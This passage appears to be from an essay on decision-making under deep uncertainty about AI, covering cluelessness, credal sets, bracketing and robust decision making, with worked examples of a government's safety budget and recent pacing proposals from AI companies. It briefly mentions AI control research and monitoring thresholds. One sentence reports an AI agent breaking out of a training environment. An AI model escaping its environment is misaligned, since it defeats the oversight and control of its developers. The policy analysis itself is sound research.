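Similar disputes arise over other dangers. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) repeats examples from Friederich: cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, research on new pathogens could help someone build a weapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

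### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we can't tell which of two acts would have better consequences overall. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes a harmless kind from a more troubling one.

Her example of the harmless kind is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children may have a murderous dictator among their descendants. The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number, so it will probably be far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

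But for every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is a matching story in which not helping her does. Greaves thinks we should give both equal credence, so these effects add nothing to the difference in expected value. This argument applies the principle of indifference only to stories that match exactly.

In what Greaves calls complex cases, we have some reasons to think that one act's indirect effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. A government hiring a safety researcher can ignore the effects of whom she delays on her way to work, but not the possibility that her work will speed up AI. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex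 cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

Greaves considers using credal sets for complex cases but isn't sure the problem is a deep one. People face the same kind of conflicting reasons when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most of them manage to use their judgement. We would think something was wrong with a person who was paralysed by every such choice.

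### Why prefer one charity to another?

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, starts from a choice that looks easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500. A donor who wants only to do the most good, counting everyone equally, would seem to have to pay for nets. Mogensen argues that she doesn't:

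1. Nearly all the difference in expected value between two acts comes from their effects on the far future. By one conservative estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.
2. The evidence about those effects is thin and conflicting. Nets could raise or lower the population, and a larger population could bring more innovation or more environmental damage. A credal set represents this better than a single probability function.
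3. Maximality is a plausible rule for choosing with a credal set. It has faults, but so do its rivals, and we can't rule it out.
4. The donor's credal set is wide enough to include at least one function under which Make-A-Wish does more good.

If all this is right, she may give to either charity.

Kollin and colleagues illustrate the argument with invented numbers. The nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. The future is worth −100 if humanity depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of depletion is 0.3 if the donor gives to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if she pays for nets. The expected value of giving to Make-A-Wish is then 6, and that of paying for nets is anywhere from −60 to 15.

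Mogensen admits he can't prove the fourth step and relies on intuition. The conclusion could also change if the donor has more options. If nets do harm by increasing the population, for instance, family planning programmes might do more good than either charity. Every function that favours Make-A-Wish over nets might rank some other option above both. E-admissibility would then forbid giving to Make-A-Wish, but maximality would still permit it unless a single alternative was better under every function.

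He doubts that maximality would require anyone to fund work on AI risk either. There is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, so people have to rely on intuitions with a poor track record.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

In a 2025 series of essays, DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes the problem worse. He thinks we need a particular kind of reason to prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone who will ever live: some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. But we understand the consequences we know about only roughly, and there are others we haven't thought of.

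He applies this to AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if their aims conflict with ours. He considers futures in which rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans permanently decide what happens, plus a category for all other futures. To calculate the value of control research, he multiplies the change it makes to each future's probability by that future's value, then adds up the results. The table shows one calculation based on what he calls "wild guesses".

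| Who decides the future | Change in probability | Value of that future | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.0058 |

If a future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total becomes −0.0122, so the research makes the world worse even though it does what its funders wanted. The total is negative whenever that future is worth less than 1.42, so the research can do harm even if that future is worth twice as much as one under rogue AI. This happens because nearly half the probability taken from rogue AI goes to "anything else", which has a value of zero in the calculation.

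In another of DiGiovanni's calculations, control research makes rogue AI 0.2 points less likely. The research does good if benevolent humans take charge instead, but slight harm if four-fifths of that probability goes to futures worse than rogue AI, such as some that might follow a war. He also suggests that control measures could make AI companies complacent, and that the field could attract people who would have reduced the danger more by doing something else.

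Some critics say that the consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out in expectation, as they do when we help an old lady cross the road. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one of them breaks the symmetry. Someone who learns of a new way for safety work to backfire should probably suspect there are more, but she has no rule for how much more suspicious to be.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that our ignorance is this severe. They don't think any reasonable credal set contains a probability function under which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident. They argue that even if we know extinction would be bad, the path from a grant to extinction or survival is so complex that we may not know whether the grant raises or lowers the risk.

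DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns the aim of benefiting everyone, everywhere, for all time. He accepts that values such as honesty and compassion can still guide people, and that we aren't clueless about ordinary aims. We can know that walking along a busy road with our eyes shut is dangerous without a theory of the far future. A government that wants to protect its citizens from AI for the next few decades falls between these two cases. It doesn't have to compare far-future civilisations, but it has no experience of managing transformative AI.

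### Is one of the premises false?

Mogensen says at the end of his paper that he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities. If they are right, one of his premises must be false. He later said he was most inclined to reject maximality, on the grounds that it gives too much influence to probability functions under which the nets do harm, but he had no replacement that satisfied him.

The philosopher Richard Chappell is more confident. He thinks it is surely false that a benevolent person might as well support a charity that spreads malaria as one that prevents it, so we should reject any theory of credal sets that implies this. Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bed nets with one that grants wishes, but if the nets might do harm overall, a charity with exactly the opposite effects might do good. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive which act has the best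 total consequences, so an intuition about the total is only as reliable as our knowledge of the consequences.

Chappell's argument is much more persuasive for malaria nets than for AI safety. Most people are surer that preventing malaria is good than they are of any theory of probability. Few informed people are that sure that a pause in AI development would be good, so a government can't dismiss an argument just because it implies that a pause might do harm.

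The argument might also apply too widely. Reasonable people disagree about taxes, wars and whether to have children, and maximality could permit almost anything in those cases too. DiGiovanni thinks we are clueless only when our understanding is so coarse that the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a competition entry that criticises his argument, objects that it is unclear how coarse our understanding must be for this to happen; AI policy may well be a borderline case.

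The objection that a forced choice reveals a best guess is no stronger here than it was against intervals. If a government waits because it promised to cut taxes, its choice doesn't show that it thinks *k* is below 0.53.

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) agrees that simply assigning numbers to everything is too glib, but argues for keeping precise credences and treating them as fragile, meaning that new evidence or further thought could easily change them. For example, a government that treats every value of *k* from −0.5 to 1 as equally likely would wait, since the average is only 0.25, but it would pay up to about 1.3 units to learn the true value before deciding.

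### Setting aside the unclear effects

Many people feel that the donor should pay for the nets because she knows they help children now and has no idea what they do to the far future. Kollin and colleagues turn this feeling into a rule they call bracketing, which sets aside the effects a person is clueless about and compares the options on the rest. In their numerical example, this leaves 10 for the nets and 1 for the wish.

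The simplest version considers each person separately and sets aside everyone for whom the better option is unclear. Kollin and colleagues show that this version can go badly wrong. In the table, two plans affect four people, and the probability that AI arrives soon could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, AI arrives soon | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
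| Plan B, AI arrives soon | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Plan A, AI arrives late | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Plan B, AI arrives late | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which plan is better for persons 2 and 3, so the simple version sets them aside. Persons 1 and 4 both do better under Plan A, so it selects A, even though B produces more good whenever AI arrives.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Plan B is clearly better for all four people together, so this version selects B. Suppose instead that one official compares the plans for persons 1 and 2, and another compares them for persons 3 and 4. In each pair the comparison is clear only for the person who gains 1 from Plan A, so both officials choose A. If they merge their offices, they should switch to B. Kollin and colleagues accept this reversal because persons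 2 and 3 together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone.

The safety budget has a more serious grouping problem. Kollin and colleagues allow effects to be grouped by person, by short episodes in people's lives, or by regions of space and time. Suppose every citizen pays an equal share of the Modest programme now and bears an equal share of its effects later. If the government groups effects by person, it is unclear whether anyone will gain, which leaves no basis for a decision. If it groups them by date, only the present cost is clear, so it should set aside the later effects and wait.

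Grouping effects by date would count against any precaution that has a definite cost now and might do either good or harm later. Bracketing can explain why someone would pay for malaria nets despite their unknown effects, but whether it can guide government decisions about AI safety depends on how effects are grouped, a choice that has nothing to do with AI.

### Waiting, choosing freely or finding out

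Cluelessness is not in itself a reason to do nothing, because a government that can't tell whether Large is better than Wait also can't tell whether Wait is better. Uncertainty about the sign of *k* favours waiting only when combined with a further decision rule, such as maximin, or with probabilities that make the expected benefit too small.

It can also favour finding out whether the programmes work before choosing. Suppose *k* is either −0.5 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The government can spend 1 unit on a study that will reveal the value of *k*. It will then choose Large if the programmes work and Wait if they backfire.

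| | Expected loss if the probability that *k* = 1 is 0.2 | Expected loss if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 50 |
| Modest | 61 | 45.25 |
| Large | 76 | 44.5 |
| Study first | 49 | 42 |

The study has the lowest expected loss at both ends of the interval and everywhere in between, so even maximality requires it.

A less reliable study may be worth nothing. If it gives the right answer only four times in five, a favourable result will raise the interval to between 0.5 and 0.97. Wait is still best below about 0.69 and Large above about 0.87, so the government will have spent 1 unit without ruling out any of the three budgets under maximality. DiGiovanni raises a similar doubt about research on whether to pause AI, since answering the tractable questions doesn't help if the sign of a pause's effect still depends on the intractable ones.

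Research is therefore most useful when one measurable fact largely determines whether a precaution helps. Whether a pause helps, for example, might depend mainly on how far ahead the careful developers are. For a new safety method, the deciding fact might be how much it improves a model's performance on commercial tasks, which developers can test before publishing the method.

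## Which plans hold up whether AI comes early or late?

Every rule so far for choosing a budget has started with an opinion about the future, even if only an interval. Many policy analysts instead start with a plan, look for conditions in which it would fail, and only then ask how plausible those conditions are.

The approach grew out of an argument at RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1980s. Some of its analysts used computer simulations of war that their colleagues distrusted. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome, since everybody knew which forces were about to meet. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions. RAND researchers later worked out how a model that can't predict might still help. People can run it thousands of times to see when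 a plan works and when it doesn't.

### Robust decision making

RAND's name for the method is robust decision making. It has five steps, which analysts usually go through more than once:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans open to them and the things they don't know. Analysts connect these in a model.
2. The analysts run each plan through many possible futures, without first deciding which futures are likely.
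3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate a plan's successes from its failures.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.
5. They choose signposts, which are observable events that would show the plan's assumptions failing, and settle in advance how to respond.

Helgeson illustrates the backward reasoning with Boston's water supply. The goal is a 95 percent chance of meeting all demand in any given year. Analysts work out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss that goal. Climate scientists then only have to judge how likely the region is to become too dry, which is easier than forecasting its whole climate. Planners lose some detail, because "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortages. The threshold for "too dry" also depends on the plan, so a larger reservoir would need a different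 one.

In the safety-budget example, a budget counts as failing if another has a lower expected loss. If the programmes work as intended, Wait fails once *p* exceeds 0.27, so an official who puts *p* at 0.35 and one who puts it at 0.6 can agree to reject Wait without settling their dispute. If the programmes provide only a fraction *k* of their intended protection, Modest costs 8 and saves 30 × *p* × *k*. Wait then fails when *p* × *k* exceeds 0.27, which requires both that transformative AI is fairly likely to come soon and that the programmes work fairly well.

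Modest and Large fail in different conditions, so the next step is to look for a better plan. Suppose the government funds Modest now and adds a top-up costing 12 units only if a signpost shows that transformative AI is about to arrive. Assume that the top-up prevents another 25 units of harm, compared with 30 if the government had spent the money at the start. The expected loss is then 8 + 57*p*.

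| | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.35 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| Modest | 15 | 32.5 | 50 |
| Large | 24 | 34 | 44 |
| Modest with a late top-up | 13.7 | 28.0 | 42.2 |

The new plan beats Modest and Large for every *p* in the interval from 0.1 to 0.6, so even the permissive rules would now exclude those two. It also beats Wait when *p* is above about 0.19. But these results depend on the signpost being reliable and the late top-up still working. If the top-up prevented less than 22 units, Large would be better at the upper end of the interval.

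Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues for using methods designed for deep uncertainty when some transformation of society is inevitable and experts are sure to be surprised. He argues that analysis based on predictions can then undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He wants experts to use several models, keep learning, and develop plans with the people who have a stake in them.

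A 2026 proposal would apply robust decision making to AI emergencies, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A model would generate tens of thousands of variations, differing for example in whether Taiwan's chip factories survive, are sabotaged or stop because their staff stay at home, and in whether the United States has stockpiled chips. Policy groups would test their plans against all of these and prepare responses for the cases where the plans fail. The proposal reports no known case of anyone doing this for AI governance. It also warns that outsiders may see a signpost only when it is already time to act, because companies and governments keep important developments secret.

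### How good is good enough?

Once we know where each plan fails, we still need a rule for choosing among them. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

If the government would accept an expected loss of 30, it should choose Modest, which stays within that limit for values of *p* up to 0.31, compared with 0.30 for Wait and 0.25 for Large. If it would accept a loss of 40, it should choose Large, which stays within the limit up to 0.50, compared with 0.46 for Modest and 0.40 for Wait. If it would accept only 20, it should choose Wait. A government that can't say how likely transformative AI is must instead decide how large a loss it can tolerate, and its choice of plan depends just as much on that decision.

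Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask why anyone should settle for a good enough option when a rule for finding the best one can also take account of robustness. Minimax regret is one such rule. If the government would accept a loss of 60, all three budgets are good enough throughout its interval, and robust satisficing can't choose between them. A defender of robust satisficing could point out that engineers build lifts to carry several times the load they expect. The margin protects against failures that nobody thought of, which an exact calculation of the best design would leave out.

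Their other challenge is that the rule may depend on the very probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. This problem arises when each budget succeeds in some futures where another fails, because someone then has to decide which set of futures is wider. It doesn't arise when only *p* varies and the goal is to keep the loss below a fixed level. Each budget is then good enough up to some value of *p*, and the one with the highest such value succeeds wherever the others do.

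If *p* can be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and *k* can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, there are 30 possible futures. A budget counts as good enough if its expected loss is within 5 units of the best budget's. The table shows how many of the six values of *p* each budget is good enough for.

| Effectiveness of the programmes (*k*) | Wait | Modest | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
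| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Total out of 30 | 27 | 18 | 9 |

Wait seems by far the most robust plan, but in two-fifths of these futures the programmes do little or nothing. If the analyst had included only the last two values of *k*, Modest would have come first with ten futures, ahead of Wait with nine and Large with seven. Counting futures gives each one equal weight, so it brings back the principle of indifference and its dependence on how the possibilities are partitioned.

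Mogensen and Thorstad also look to voting theory for support for robust satisficing. One could treat each future as a voter who approves of every plan that is good enough in that future, and choose the plan with the most approvals. But voters normally count equally because they are people with equal rights, and that reason doesn't apply to futures.

Analysts can avoid the objection by not adding up the columns. They can instead report that Wait does badly only when transformative AI is likely and the programmes work, and let officials judge whether that is plausible. Officials still have to judge a probability, but they do it openly, at the end of the analysis, and for a single question.

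### Preparing for early and late arrival

In Forethought's essay, Ord warns policymakers not to pick whichever credible date suits them and plan as if it were certain. He also warns them not to wait for the uncertainty to clear. He thinks it probably won't clear until the events have begun, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible.

He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by putting more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify. But people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and bet on early arrival, which would leave too little work that pays off if AI comes late.

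Some projects are useful only if transformative AI arrives late. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building a movement, completing a PhD, writing a book and rising through a government department. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, and he is now glad he wrote it. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving before then, so a new book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

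The same calculation works with an interval. If the probability of AI arriving within ten years is between 0.1 and 0.6, a project that takes ten years and is useless if AI arrives first has an expected value between 40 and 90 percent of its full value. If that full value is more than 2.5 times the value of a project that costs the same and produces its benefits immediately, the ten-year project is the better choice at every probability in the interval. Ord thinks differences of that size between a person's options are common. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time after allowing for early arrival. The figure isn't higher partly because few people work on AI safety now, so an extra year of work probably does more good today than later.

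Late arrival would also change which plans can work. If transformative AI comes in 2035, we don't yet know who will be US president, and the leading AI companies may be different from today's. By then, American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. The public may have turned against AI because of unemployment, or stopped listening to people whose warnings seemed not to come true. Ord concludes that those preparing for late arrival should rely less on the details of today's politics and avoid statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

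He gives this advice mainly to the community as a whole. One researcher can work entirely on early arrival if enough others prepare for late arrival, but a government that funds most of the work in its country has to prepare for both.

### What is waiting worth?

Waiting can still be valuable if a government learns something and can act on it in time. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled a new technology whose dangers become clear only gradually, and which industries may be unable to give up after a disaster. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster as experience suggests it is safe. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

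Caution in that model means holding back AI, while waiting in the safety-budget example holds back the protection against it. Both keep an option open, but a government that delays safety spending keeps its money and may lose the chance to prepare.

Suppose the government spends nothing until a perfect signal tells it that transformative AI is about to arrive. It then pays 20 units for a late response that removes *r* units of harm. If AI never arrives within the decade, it loses nothing, so its expected loss is

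*p* × (100 + 20 − *r*)

At *p* = 0.35 this is lower than Modest's 32.5 only if *r* is above 27. The late response would have to be nearly half as effective as an early Large programme, which removes 60 units for the same money. At *p* = 0.6 the late response would have to remove more than 47 units to beat Large. If signals were imperfect and the government also responded to false alarms in one of every ten decades when AI wasn't coming, the threshold for *r* at *p* = 0.35 would rise to 31.

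How much a late response can achieve depends on the kind of protection. A government could prepare emergency powers over data centres and use them within days, but it couldn't fit years of research on controlling AI systems into the same time, however much it spent.

### Acting on what AI can do

One way to get an earlier signal is to watch what AI systems can do. A government or company can decide in advance to take a certain precaution once AI reaches a certain level of capability, so it doesn't have to forecast when that will happen.

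On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a rule of this kind for all leading AI companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

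Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves out what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Constantin also reports OpenAI's statement that it interrupted work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a training environment. But a signpost needs a number before it can trigger anything, and without an agreed response it is only a warning.

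On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay that had already begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to slow down but rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it then had, though no incident had prompted the delay. One commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

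Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It expects a larger effect from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop better ones. Amodei has committed Anthropic to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

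| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run put off by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year until the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself |

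These estimates come from the group that had to revise its model in November, so the ranking of the measures is more credible than the exact figures. Days of delay are also a poor gauge of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If six weeks of work makes it much harder to steal the company's models, the delay could reduce the harm a good deal while hardly changing the date.

The AI Futures Project has a broader objection to waiting for a danger threshold. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers rules under which a company must stop only if it can't convince auditors that a model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it built anything dangerous. Other countries might doubt a promise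 to stop later, and have too little time to negotiate when the time came. No one knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous ones. Westover accepts that such rules could also stop development for too long.

Setting a capability threshold still requires a forecast. Suppose a response takes six months to put in place and AI's score on some scale rises by one point a month. The trigger must then be at least six points below the dangerous level, or twelve if progress is twice as fast. Under METR's range for Anthropic's recent acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, the trigger would have to be about 8 to 18 points below. That range is wide, but a six-month forecast is much easier to check and correct than a date for transformative AI.

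### Measures that help in any case

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt measures that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They have since called their general approach resilience.

Better software security could be such a measure, since it protects people from ordinary criminals as well as from dangerous AI. Suppose the Modest programme consisted of work like this and prevented 9 units of ordinary losses whether or not transformative AI arrived. That benefit would exceed the programme's cost of 8, so the programme would beat Wait at every value of *p*, even if it did nothing about transformative AI. Before, a government that followed the maximin rule and doubted the programme's effectiveness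 refused to fund it. Now that government should prefer the programme to Wait, as long as it is sure the programme can't make AI more dangerous.

This test keeps a government from wasting money, but not from spending too little. The original Large programme fails the test because it has no side benefits and costs 20 units if there is no danger. Yet at *p* = 0.6 its expected loss is 16 units lower than Wait's. One reader of the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high, and questioned the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would raise it.
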